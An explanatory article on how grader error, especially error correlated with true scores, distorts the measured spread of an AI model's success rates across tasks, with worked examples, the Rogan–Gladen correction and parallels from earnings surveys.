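# Separating Grader Error from True Differences in AI Capability When the Two Are Correlated

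## What are true spread and grader error?

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, often with many attempts at each, and a grader decides which attempts succeeded. The grader may be a person, a script that runs tests, or a second language model. Success rates often differ a lot between tasks, such as 35% on one and 80% on another. They differ partly because the model is better at some tasks than others, and partly because the grader passes some bad work and fails some good work, and may do so more on one task than on another. The practical problem is to tell how much of the variation comes from each.

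An average score doesn't show how much a model's results vary across tasks. A model that succeeds half the time on every task averages 50%, and so does a model that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, but anyone deciding where to rely on them would treat them very differently. Similarly, a model that lies in 2% of conversations in every setting has the same average as one that always lies in one setting out of fifty and never in the others.

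### Capability, propensity and the spread across tasks

A capability is something a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is something a model tends to do, whether or not anyone wants it to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits as propensities, and tests four: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also separates the two. It lists offensive hacking and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and hallucination, discriminatory bias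 and collusion with other AI systems as propensities.

Capabilities and propensities need different scoring. In the usual model of a capability, more ability always means a better chance of success. A propensity can be too strong for the situation as well as too weak, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores responses against an interval with a lower and an upper limit. This difference matters less for grader error, because in both cases the evaluator relies on a fallible grader to measure a rate for each task or setting, either how often the model solves the task or how often the behaviour appears. "Success" below means either solving the task or showing the behaviour.

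The spread across tasks is also distinct from the differences between models, which are the subject of most writing on the reliability of AI evaluations. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* splits the variation in benchmark scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the test item, a part due to particular models being unusually good or bad at particular items, and a residual. It defines reliability as the model's share of the total. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) follows the same logic for AI agents. It counts as error any variation that it can't trace beyond a single combination of model, item and set-up, because such variation can change the ranking. That is the right choice for a leaderboard, which tries to average away the variation from item to item. Here the model is fixed, and that variation is the quantity to measure. A benchmark can rank models very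 reliably and still badly misrepresent where any one of them is strong.

### The terms

The *true score* on a task is the score a faultless grader would give. If the model attempts the task repeatedly, the true score is the model's underlying success rate, which may differ slightly from the share of successes in any one batch. The *judged score* is the score the actual grader gives or, for repeated attempts, the share it passes. *Grader error* is the judged score minus the true score, so a positive error means the grader was too generous.

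The *true spread* is the standard deviation of true scores across tasks, which is roughly how far a typical task's true score lies from the average. Its square is the variance. The covariance measures whether error moves together with the true score. It is calculated by multiplying each task's difference from the average true score by its difference from the average error, then averaging the products over all tasks. The covariance is positive if tasks with high true scores tend to have high errors, negative if they tend to have low ones, and zero if there is no straight-line tendency either way. Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations of the true score and the error gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1.

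Grader error has two parts. *Repeat noise* changes when the model attempts the task again and the grader grades again, and it averages out over enough repetitions. It includes luck in the attempts, since a model with a true success rate of 50% may well succeed 17 times out of 28. *Persistent error* remains however often the same grader repeats the work. If a judge favors confident prose and the model writes confidently about chemistry, the judge will overrate its chemistry answers, and averaging over more runs won't correct this.

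Persistent error doesn't always distort the spread. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but inaccurate. It still measures the difference between a warm day and a cold one correctly. A thermometer that rises only six degrees for every ten is just as consistent, but it understates every difference. The *slope* measures this second kind of error. It is how much the expected judged score rises when the true score rises by one unit. A slope below one shrinks the differences between tasks, and a slope above one exaggerates them.

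Two numbers describe the mistakes of a grader that only passes or fails attempts. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly successful attempts it passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly failed attempts it fails. Estimating either number requires *trusted labels*, which are verdicts that the evaluator treats as the truth when checking the grader. They usually come from experts or from a mechanical check such as running the code. Treating them as the truth is partly a convention. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes human verdicts as the ground truth and assumes that the humans either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

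Sometimes the data don't determine a single value for the true spread, and the evaluator can only give *bounds*, the range of values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose that judged scores have a standard deviation of 12 points after repeat noise is removed, and that they lie on a straight line when plotted against true scores, with a slope between 0.5 and 0.8. The true spread is then between 15 points (12/0.8) and 24 points (12/0.5).

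### A running example

Take 200 tasks on which a model's true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. A judge passes 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7. Lee and colleagues use a judge with these same error rates as an illustration. Their interest is in the average score over a test set, but the arithmetic works for a single task as well. The judge passes nine tenths of the successes and three tenths of the failures, which comes to:

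expected judged rate = 0.30 + 0.60 × true rate

The slope is therefore 0.6. In percentages:

| True success rate | Expected judged rate | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | +26 points |
| 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

As the model's true success rate rises, the judge has fewer failures to pass by mistake and more successes to reject by mistake. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true rate of 75%.

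Across the 200 tasks, the expected judged rates have a standard deviation of 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. The evaluator doesn't observe these rates, only the verdicts on about 28 attempts per task, which adds repeat noise with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Luck in the attempts accounts for about a third of the variance of this noise. It would have a standard deviation of 8.7 points under a faultless grader, but the slope of 0.6 reduces that to about 5.2 points in the judged rates. The other two thirds of the variance comes from which attempts the judge happens to get wrong. Repeat noise is uncorrelated with the expected rates, so the two variances add (144 + 81 = 225), and the judged rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points.

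So the judge makes the model look better and more even than it is. The evaluator sees success rates that average 60% and vary by 15 points, but the true rates average 50% and vary by 20 points.

This judge is a simple case because its sensitivity and specificity are the same on every task. Real graders may also err more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even so, this judge's persistent error falls linearly as the true rate rises, so its correlation with the true rate is −1. Adding the repeat noise weakens the correlation between total grader error and the true rate to about −0.67.

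### Classical and non-classical error

Statisticians call error classical when it is unrelated to the true value. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) describes this as the assumption behind most discussions of measurement error in economics, and states it in terms of correlation. *Generalized measurement error* (Kroc, 2023) uses a stricter version, in which errors average to zero at every true value. The strictest version is full independence, where nothing about the error, including its size, depends on the true value.

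The repeat noise in the running example shows why the three versions are worth distinguishing. Its standard deviation is 9.4 points on a task with an expected judged rate of 50%, but only 5.7 points on one at 90%. Because its size depends on the true score, it doesn't satisfy the strictest version. Its average is zero everywhere, so it satisfies the other two, which is enough for measuring a spread, whereas the persistent error satisfies none of the three.

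Non-classical error is correlated with the true value. For example, Bound and Krueger compared the earnings people reported in a United States government survey with Social Security payroll tax records for the same people over two years. Low earners tended to overstate their pay and high earners to understate it, so the errors were negatively correlated with true earnings. The errors were also correlated across the two years, so asking again a year later would not have averaged them out. A grader's errors have the same two properties if it scores weak work too high and strong work too low in run after run.

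Even a careful, well-calibrated grader can make non-classical errors. Kroc also discusses Berkson error, which is unrelated to the *judged* score instead of the true one, and uses a generalised form of it to define an expert rater. A cautious grader who reports the best estimate the evidence allows will give two tasks the same score if the evidence doesn't distinguish them, so the estimates vary less than the true values. On average, the estimates are too high where the true value is low and too low where it is high.

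### Two meanings of "true score"

Psychologists have used the phrase "true score" for more than a century, but in their standard theory it means something else. *True scores* (Borsboom, 2005) recounts that in 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the average judgment of competent critics of a student essay as the true judgment, and departures from that average as errors. Classical test theory, which grew out of this idea, defines a person's true score as the average score the same test would give over endless repetitions. Error is the difference between the score on a particular occasion and that average. These definitions alone imply that error averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the true score.

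People remember their answers, learn and get tired, so nobody can run the repetitions on them. Lord and Novick, whose 1968 treatise gave the theory its standard form, borrowed a thought experiment in which someone asks a Mr Brown for his view of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again. A language model or automated judge that starts every attempt with an empty context comes close to meeting that condition in practice. In AI evaluations, one can therefore approach the classical true score by spending more on computing.

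Averaging more verdicts from the same grader does not remove that grader's persistent error. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, illustrates this with an absurd test that adds up a person's answers to a few unrelated questions, such as whether they are over six feet tall, and multiplies the sum by the number of letters in their name. The result has a well-defined classical true score and is probably highly reliable. The same would be true of a judge that scored essays by counting words. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, a current reference work, keep the classical definition and treat rater bias as a threat to validity that rarely enters into estimates of reliability.

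We use the other meaning here, the "Platonic" true score, which is the score a faultless grader would give. The evaluator wants to know about the model, and the classical true score describes the model and the grader together. Borsboom thinks the Platonic meaning is a mistake in psychology, one that keeps returning despite repeated criticism. His objection is strong where nobody can say what a faultless measurement would be, as with extraversion, but much weaker where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Essays fall in between, and their Platonic true score is only as definite as the trusted labels it is based on.

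With the Platonic meaning, error can be correlated with the true score. Borsboom's example is the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, where the Platonic true score is 1 for a patient who has the disease and 0 for one who doesn't. If a test correctly identifies 80% of ill patients and 70% of healthy ones, the classical true score is 0.80 for every ill patient and 0.30 for every healthy one. Compared with the Platonic true scores, the test is on average 0.20 too low for the ill and 0.30 too high for the healthy.

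Psychologists argued over this in the late 1960s. Klein and Cleary (1967) were among those who showed that Platonic true scores cause problems for classical test theory. With yes-or-no ratings, for example, a rater can only underrate a trait that is present and only overrate one that is absent, so any errors correlate negatively with the truth. Philip Levy disagreed with them, and in 1969 he summed up the classical position: "Nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory". If error is uncorrelated with the true score by definition, no observation could show otherwise.

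Joreskog, Linn and Werts (1971), in *A Congeneric Model for Platonic True Scores*, tried to resolve the controversy with a model in which true scores take only two values and errors are still uncorrelated with them. We can see how this might work in the Alzheimer's example. If the two true values are 0.80 and 0.30 instead of 1 and 0, the correlation disappears, but the gap between ill and healthy shrinks from 1 to 0.5 even though the patients haven't changed. Relabelling the running example in the same way gives classical true scores with a standard deviation of 12 points. An evaluator who removes the repeat noise from the observed 15 also gets 12, which is 8 points less than the spread in what the model can do.

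## Why does subtracting error variance give the wrong spread?

The step from 15 points to 12 in the running example is a standard correction. Random error makes scores vary more than the things they measure, so the analyst estimates the error variance and subtracts it from the variance of the scores. Labor economists do this when they estimate how much schools differ in their effects on pupils' test scores. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) applies the correction to 46 middle schools in Boston. The estimated school effects have a standard deviation of 0.221, in standard deviations of pupils' scores, and their squared standard errors average 0.010. The corrected spread is the square root of 0.221² − 0.010, or 0.197.

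AI evaluators have begun to do the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a model's scores into the variance of its expected scores across questions and the average variance of its scores when it answers the same question repeatedly. Wang wants error bars for comparing models and takes the scoring as given, so the formula has no term for a grader's mistakes. If a fallible judge does the scoring, the formula's expected scores are averages of the scores the judge gives, including its mistakes.

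### The variance identity

Write T for a task's true score, E for the grader error and J for the judged score, so that J = T + E. On each task, the distance of J from its average is the distance of T from its average plus the distance of E from its average. Squaring that sum and averaging over the tasks gives:

Var(J) = Var(T) + Var(E) + 2 Cov(T, E)

The usual correction treats the last term as zero. If it is zero, Var(J) − Var(E) equals Var(T) and the correction is right. If high true scores go with low errors, the last term is negative and the error may not inflate the spread at all. The judged spread is smaller than the true spread exactly when Var(E) + 2 Cov(T, E) is below zero, or equivalently when:

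Cov(T, E) / Var(E) < −1/2

In the running example, the true scores have a variance of 400. The error has a variance of 145, with 64 from persistent error and 81 from repeat noise. Persistent error falls by 0.4 points for every point the true score rises, so the covariance is −0.4 × 400, or −160. The identity gives an observed variance of 400 + 145 − 320 = 225, which matches the 15-point spread the evaluator observes. The ratio of covariance to error variance is −160/145, or about −1.1, well past the threshold.

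A negative correlation makes the judged spread too small only if it is below minus one half of SD(E)/SD(T). With an error of 12 points and a true spread of 20, any correlation below −0.30 is low enough. If the error is as large as the true spread, the correlation has to be below −0.5, and if the error is more than twice as large, no correlation is strong enough.

Workers' earnings reports at one American manufacturing company understated the variance of earnings in one year and overstated it in another. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) compared the reports with the company's payroll, using log earnings so that the variance measures proportional inequality. For each one-unit increase in true log earnings, the error fell by about 0.10 in 1982 and about 0.17 in 1986. The paper's figures imply that the reports made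 the variance two or three percent too low in 1982 but about nine percent too high in 1986, even though the error fell more steeply with true earnings in the later year. True earnings varied unusually widely in 1982, a year of high unemployment at the firm, so the errors were small by comparison, and even a weak tendency for them to fall as earnings rose was enough to outweigh the variance they added.

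### Earnings in a survey and in tax records

A single firm is a narrow sample, but Gottschalk and Huynh (2006), in *Are Earnings Inequality and Mobility Overstated?*, studied the same problem in a national survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation. They matched respondents to their tax records using the Social Security numbers they gave, which worked for 77% of the sample. The analysis uses 3,742 yearly observations of men aged 25 to 62 who were not in school and had some earnings. They treat the tax record as the true score and the gap between the survey and the tax record as the error, then apply the variance identity and the threshold of minus one half.

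The errors were large. Their variance was 0.34, half the variance of log earnings in the tax records. Classical errors of that size would have pushed measured inequality up by half. Measured inequality went down instead:

| | Tax records | Survey | Survey, if its errors had been classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of log earnings | 0.68 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Correlation of log earnings with the previous year's | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

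Subtraction gives the wrong spread here because the survey error fell by 0.34 for each one-unit rise in tax-record log earnings, so the slope of survey earnings on tax-record earnings was about 0.66. The covariance between the error and tax-record earnings, divided by the error variance, is about −0.68. Subtracting the error variance from the survey variance in the usual way would have left 0.22, about a third of the variance in the tax records. The uncorrected survey variance was much closer to the tax-record variance.

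The correlation between one year's earnings and the next was almost the same in the tax records (0.834) and the survey (0.831), for two reasons. The compression was similar in both years (the error fell by 0.34 per unit of earnings in one and 0.29 in the other), and shrinking two sets of numbers by similar factors hardly affects their correlation. Respondents who overstated earnings by one unit in one year also tended to overstate them by 0.54 units in the next, whereas random errors would have cut the correlation in half. So an evaluator who finds that a model's profile of strong and weak tasks is stable from one release to the next has learned little about whether the judge gets the spread right.

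Gottschalk and Huynh use tax records as the standard against which they compare the survey, but they don't insist that the records are correct. The compression was strong in the lowest third of earners and weaker above that, so a single slope only summarizes a curved relationship.

### Subtracting the noise, or all of the error

The identity puts all grader error into one term. To see what removing only the repeat noise does, write b(T) for the persistent error on a task with true score T. Repeat noise averages zero on every task, so it has no covariance with T or b(T). Suppose for the moment that all tasks with the same true score get the same persistent error. Then:

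Var(J) = Var(T + b(T)) + average noise variance

If the judge passes a share p of n attempts at a task, p(1 − p)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance on that task. For a task with 17 passes out of 28, the estimated standard deviation of the noise is about 9.4 points. The estimated variances average about 81 over all 200 tasks. Subtracting 81 from the observed variance of 225 leaves 144, which again gives a standard deviation of 12 points, the correct spread of T + b(T) but not of T.

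A more careful evaluator might get trusted labels for some of the tasks, work out the judge's total error on each, and subtract the variance of those errors. This gives 225 − 145 = 80, or a spread of 8.9 points, which is a worse answer even though the evaluator knows more about the judge. Subtracting 145 removes the variance that the errors add, but it doesn't restore the 320 that their covariance with the true score takes away.

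The same holds for any judge whose expected scores lie on a straight line with slope β. Subtracting the repeat noise leaves β² times the true variance, and subtracting the total error variance leaves (2β − 1) times the true variance. The second result is smaller by (1 − β)² times the true variance, whether the slope is above or below one. At a slope of 0.9 the difference hardly matters, since the estimated spreads are 90% and 89% of the true spread. At a slope of 0.5, subtracting the total error variance leaves nothing, and below 0.5 it gives a negative variance. Analysts commonly round negative variances up to zero. Here they would then report that a model is equally good at everything, when the estimate is zero because the judge doesn't distinguish well between the model's stronger and weaker work.

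Persistent error can also differ between tasks with the same true score, as when a judge likes the model's style in chemistry and dislikes it in history. Removing noise doesn't remove the variance from this leftover error, which raises the corrected spread. In the running example, a leftover with a standard deviation of 16 points would bring the variance after noise removal to 144 + 256 = 400, and the evaluator would report the correct spread of 20 points by accident. In the earnings survey, most of the error was of this kind, and the slope accounts for only about 0.08 of the 0.34 error variance.

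Published work on judges often ignores the distinction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score each of 58 responses 50 times, and calculated how much of the variance was between responses and how much was between repetitions. Yagubyan attributes the part between responses to "genuine quality differences", but that part also contains the judge's persistent error. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) makes this point about judges that score answers against checklists, where errors repeated within an answer are mixed into the variance between answers.

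*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a finer breakdown, with separate effects for items, prompt wordings and repetitions. It assumes that these random effects are independent and average zero, so their variances add. That is a reasonable way to describe the judged scores. But if the judge is too generous on hard items under every wording, that generosity is part of the item effect, and adding the variances correctly won't separate it from the model's performance.

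### Two judges, one set of data

Even a large amount of data on the judged scores may not be enough to determine the slope. Suppose a different judge passes every successful attempt and also some failures. It catches most failures on tasks where the model rarely succeeds, because they are obvious, but passes many on tasks where the model usually succeeds, because they are near misses. If the share of failures it passes rises so that the expected judged rate is always 1.2 times the true rate, the judge exaggerates differences between tasks, with a slope of 1.2.

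Now suppose the model's true success rates still average 50% but have a standard deviation of only 10 points. The expected judged rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 12 points, as they did with the compressing judge in the running example. The table shows what each expected judged rate would mean under the two judges.

| Expected judged rate | True rate, compressing judge (slope 0.6) | True rate, exaggerating judge (slope 1.2) | Failures the exaggerating judge passes |
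|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 48% | 30% | 40% | 13% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 33% |
| 84% | 90% | 70% | 47% |

The repeat noise is also the same. A judge either passes or fails each attempt, so the noise in a task's pass rate depends only on the expected judged rate and the number of attempts. In both cases the evaluator sees a variance of 144 + 81 = 225, or a judged spread of 15 points. Subtracting the noise variance of 81 gives a spread of 12 points, but the true spread is 20 in one case and 10 in the other.

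The match goes beyond the variance. If the true rates under the exaggerating judge are those of the running example moved halfway toward 50%, every task has the same chance of any given number of passes in both cases. Running the model a thousand times per task would establish the figure of 12 very precisely but wouldn't help the evaluator choose between 10 and 20. A second run wouldn't help either, because the pass rates in two separate runs of 28 attempts would have a correlation of 0.64 under both judges.

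Estimating the true spread requires knowing how the error varies with the true score, as well as how large the error is. For the exaggerating judge, the error variance is 85 (4 from persistent error and 81 from noise), and the error's covariance with the true score is +20. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance gives 225 − 85 = 140, or a spread of 11.8 points, which is too high. The same method gave 8.9 points for the compressing judge, which was far too low. This problem also affects regressions that use data labeled by language models. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), classical error only weakens an estimated relationship, while errors correlated with the true values can bias it in either direction and even reverse its sign.

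### When only the size of the noise changes

Grader error can depend on the true score in a much milder way. In the running example, the size of the repeat noise varies with the true score, but its average is always zero. Suppose the grader makes no other error, so that b(T) is zero. Even with a faultless grader, the noise in pass rates varies with the true score, because luck matters most for a model that succeeds about half the time.

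Subtracting the error variance still works when only the size of the noise depends on the true success rate. For example, if the grader makes no errors and a model succeeds 50% of the time on half the tasks and 90% of the time on the other half, the true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and a variance of 400. With four attempts per task, the noise has a standard deviation of 25 points on the harder tasks and 15 on the easier ones, so its variance averages (625 + 225)/2 = 425. The observed variance is 400 + 425 = 825, and subtracting 425 leaves the true variance of 400. Walters shows that the correction is unbiased in general if each unit's score and noise estimate are right on average. The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve, and its size can vary in any way.

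The average noise variance has to cover the whole task set, though. An evaluator who saves money by repeating only the harder tasks would subtract 625 and report a spread of 14 points, and one who repeated only the easier tasks would subtract 225 and report 24. Weighting causes trouble too. It is common to give more precise scores more weight, and a simple way is to weight each task by one over its noise variance. In this example, that would give the easier tasks nearly three times the weight of the harder ones. Even with the noise removed correctly, the average score would come out at 79% instead of 70%, and the spread at 17.6 points instead of 20. Walters notes that weighting helps when precision is unrelated to the true values, and otherwise changes the quantity being estimated.

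Scores for individual tasks are easier to distort than the spread. The usual way to improve them is shrinkage, which moves each score toward the overall average, and moves noisier scores further. Each score keeps a share of its distance from the average equal to Var(T) divided by the sum of Var(T) and the score's noise variance. In the example, that share is 64% for the easier tasks and 39% for the harder ones. On average, tasks with a true rate of 90% come out at 83%, and those with a true rate of 50% come out at 62%. If the noise were equal for all tasks, both groups would be off by about 10 points. Here the easier tasks come out 7 points too low and the harder ones 12 points too high, so shrinkage hides weaknesses more than strengths.

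Estimating the noise from each task's own few attempts makes this worse. When a model passes all four attempts, the formula p(1 − p)/(n − 1) gives a noise variance of zero, so shrinkage leaves the task at 100%. The model will do this by luck on one in sixteen of the tasks where its true pass rate is 50%. If it fails once on a task with a true pass rate of 90%, the noise estimate is large, and shrinkage moves the score from 75% to 72%. An evaluator could therefore rank a task the model passes half the time far above one it passes 90% of the time, even with the correct spread over the whole set.

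Chen, in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Econometrica, 2026), measures how much this matters in a large dataset on social mobility in American neighborhoods. One of its measures is the chance that a Black child from a poor family ends up in the top fifth of incomes. Neighborhoods with few such families have noisy estimates and also tend to have higher mobility. Ordinary shrinkage pulls them toward the overall average and so underrates many of the best places. For example, it ranks a neighborhood in Englewood, New Jersey, above one in East Richmond, California, whose estimate is noisier, even though East Richmond's raw estimate is about five percentage points higher and neighborhoods with similarly noisy estimates also do about five points better on average.

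Across 15 measures of mobility, the conventional methods achieved on average 70% of the possible reduction in squared error, and only 50% on some measures. They often did worse than the raw estimates at picking out the most mobile neighborhoods. How badly they do depends on how strongly precision and mobility are related. Chen notes that the relationship was weak enough for the measure used in a Seattle housing program that conventional shrinkage still beat the raw estimates. Chen's remedy is to let the average and the spread of the true values vary with the precision. Like the rest of this literature, it assumes that each estimate is right on average, so it can't correct the scores of a judge with a slope of 0.6.

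### Comparing the spreads of two models

Evaluators often care more about which of two models is more uneven than about the spread itself. A bad judge can still get that comparison right. Suppose model A has a true spread of 20 points, model B has a true spread of 15, and the judge has a slope of 0.6 for both. Removing the noise leaves spreads of 12 and 9. The difference has shrunk from 5 points to 3, but the results still correctly show A as a third more uneven than B.

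The evaluator has to remove sampling noise before comparing the two models' spreads, even when their slopes are equal. If both models average a 60% pass rate and make 28 attempts per task, the raw judged spreads are 15 points for A and about 13 for B, which understates the difference in spread. If the evaluator gives B only seven attempts per task, B's raw spread rises to about 20 points and B looks like the more uneven model.

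Removing noise does not correct the comparison when the judge's slope differs between models. Suppose the slope is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and their true spreads are 20 and 15 points. After noise removal, the judged spreads are 12 and 13.5 points, so B wrongly appears more uneven than A. The ratio of the judged spreads is the ratio of the true spreads multiplied by the ratio of the slopes. With these slopes, A would appear more uneven only if its true spread were more than 1.5 times B's. If their true spreads were equal, B's would appear 50% larger.

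Gottschalk and Huynh found nearly equal slopes across the demographic groups in their sample. The survey understated the variance of earnings by similar amounts in nearly every group, so comparisons of inequality between groups were similar in the survey and the tax records. Using the same survey for everyone didn't guarantee equal slopes, just as using the same judge for two models doesn't. Because the survey compressed earnings most among the lowest earners, a group made up mostly of low earners could have had a lower slope than the rest, even if it answered the same questions in the same way. Likewise, a judge whose errors follow a curve can have one slope for a weak model, whose true scores are mostly low, and a different slope for a strong one.

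## What happens to the spread when the grader only says pass or fail?

Many graders give each attempt only a pass or a fail. As with the yes-or-no ratings mentioned earlier, the grader's mistakes always depend on whether the attempt truly succeeded. Their effect on the spread across tasks depends on whether the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on every task.

### Errors on a single attempt

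If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the grader's error (its grade minus the true result) is 0 or −1 on a successful attempt and 0 or +1 on a failed one. The average error on successes is therefore minus the false-negative rate, the share of successes the grader fails. The average error on failures is the false-positive rate, the share of failures the grader passes. Since the first average is never positive and the second is never negative, they can be equal only if the grader makes no mistakes. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) gives this argument for treating misclassification as non-classical error.

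Yanagi (2018), in *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment*, gives the size of the dependence. If p is the overall share of successes, then across attempts:

Cov(truth, error) = −(false-positive rate + false-negative rate) × p(1 − p)

The judge in the running example passes 30% of failures and fails 10% of successes, and half of all attempts succeed. The covariance between the judge's error and the true outcome is −0.4 × 0.25 = −0.10, and the correlation is about −0.46.

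This result holds for individual attempts but doesn't necessarily hold for tasks. If a model succeeds on half its attempts at a task, a bad enough grader could report any rate from 0% to 100%, so its error could go either way. The direction of a task's error is certain only if the model always fails or always succeeds. This is why the exaggerating judge described earlier could have errors that rose with a task's true success rate, even though each mistake it made on an attempt marked a success down or a failure up.

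### How constant error rates compress the spread

A task's judged rate is made up of the successes the grader passes and the failures it passes by mistake. If T is the true rate, then:

expected judged rate = sensitivity × T + false-positive rate × (1 − T)

Since the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, this rearranges to:

expected judged rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × T

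If the error rates are the same on every task, this is a straight line whose slope is the sum in brackets, which statisticians call Youden's index. In the running example, the index is the 0.6 found earlier. It is below one for any imperfect grader, so constant error rates can shrink differences but never exaggerate them. If the grader does worse than chance, the index is negative and the order of the tasks reverses. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (2019) credits the corresponding 1954 result for comparisons between two groups to the statistician Irwin Bross.

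The compression of the spread depends on the sum of the two error rates, while the error in the average also depends on the balance between them. A judge that passes 20% of failures and fails 20% of successes also has a slope of 0.6, but on the running example's tasks it would report the correct average of 50%. An evaluator who checked only that the judge's average matched the experts' would find nothing wrong, even though the judge's scores would understate the 20-point spread by 8 points.

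Some judges compress the spread much more than this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an index of about 0.44 for its judge, which would shrink a true spread of 20 points to about 9. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade two models' answers to math and biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. The estimated index ranged from 0.67 to 0.09. At 0.09, the same 20-point spread would shrink to less than 2.

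### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, this correction turns a judged rate of 48% into (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60, or 30%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues proposed it for LLM judges in November 2025, with error rates estimated from trusted labels. They tried it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate the error rates of GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, and the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero.

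*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same equation to correct its estimate of how often different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar, with GPT-5.4 as the judge (sensitivity 0.871, specificity 0.968). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the equation in reverse, converting the highest acceptable failure rate into the corresponding judged rate.

All of these uses concern overall rates, but the correction also suits spreads because the labeled attempts need only have the same sensitivity and specificity as the attempts being corrected, not the same success rate. An evaluator can therefore apply it to tasks with very different success rates. A common alternative subtracts the judge's average error on the labeled attempts from the judged rate. In the running example, that would lower every task by 10 points, which corrects the average but leaves the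 spread at 12. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compares its own calibration method with Rogan–Gladen on data where about 51% of outcomes were successes. When 30% or 70% of the labeled outcomes were successes, the paper's method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below one point.

The evaluator still has to remove the repeat noise to get the spread right. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies the noise along with the true differences, so correcting the observed rates directly turns their spread of 15 points into 25. Subtracting the noise variance first gives a variance of (225 − 81)/0.6² = 400, which is the correct spread of 20 points.

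The correction can also give impossible rates. If the judge passes 7 of 28 attempts at a task, the corrected rate is (0.25 − 0.30)/0.60, or −8%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that estimates below 0% or above 100% can be a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong for the data. On a single task with few attempts, they can also occur by chance. Rounding them to 0% or 100% would reduce the spread of the estimates, so the variance calculation above needs the unrounded values.

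Uncertainty about the slope matters more for the spread than extra attempts do. Lee and colleagues estimate error rates in their simulations from 100 labeled successes and 100 labeled failures. With that many labels, a 95% interval for the slope in the running example would be about 0.49 to 0.71. Even if the evaluator knew the 12-point judged spread exactly, the true spread could be from 17 to 24 points. An evaluator who knows only minimum values for the sensitivity and specificity can still bound the slope.

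The method also works for graders that use more than two grades, but instead of two error rates, the evaluator needs the probability of each judged grade given each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulate a judge that scores 1,000 papers from 1 to 6 and avoids the extremes. Their results imply a standard deviation of 1.24 grades for the true scores, 1.15 for the judge's scores, and 1.26 after correction.

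### When error rates differ between tasks

Everything so far assumes the judge is equally reliable on every task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists this assumption as a limitation of its correction, which applies error rates from 164 labeled pairs of comments to 65,704 pairs. Lee and colleagues also accept that the length or style of a response may affect the judge. In Fiedler's study, one judge grading one model's answers had an index of 0.40 in math and 0.09 in biology.

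To see the effect on the spread, let F and S be the false-positive rate and sensitivity on a particular task, and F̄ and S̄ their averages over all tasks. Leaving repeat noise aside, the task's judged rate is:

J = F̄ + (S̄ − F̄)T + D

where D = (F − F̄)(1 − T) + (S − S̄)T

The first two terms of J are the straight line from before, with average error rates. D is the amount by which the task departs from that line because the judge is more lenient or stricter there than usual. Taking the variance over tasks gives:

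Var(J) = (S̄ − F̄)² Var(T) + Var(D) + 2(S̄ − F̄) Cov(T, D)

If the judge's error rates are constant, only the first term remains. The second term is zero or positive, and any spread it adds has nothing to do with the model. The third term is negative if the judge is more lenient on tasks that are hard for the model, and positive if the judge is more lenient on tasks that are easy for it.

Suppose half the tasks are easy for the model, with a true success rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a true success rate of 20%. The judge passes 90% of successes on both kinds of task. It passes 10% of failures on the easy tasks but 40% on the hard ones, perhaps because mistakes there are subtler. The model makes the same number of attempts at every task.

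| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Judged rate | 74% | 50% | 24 points |
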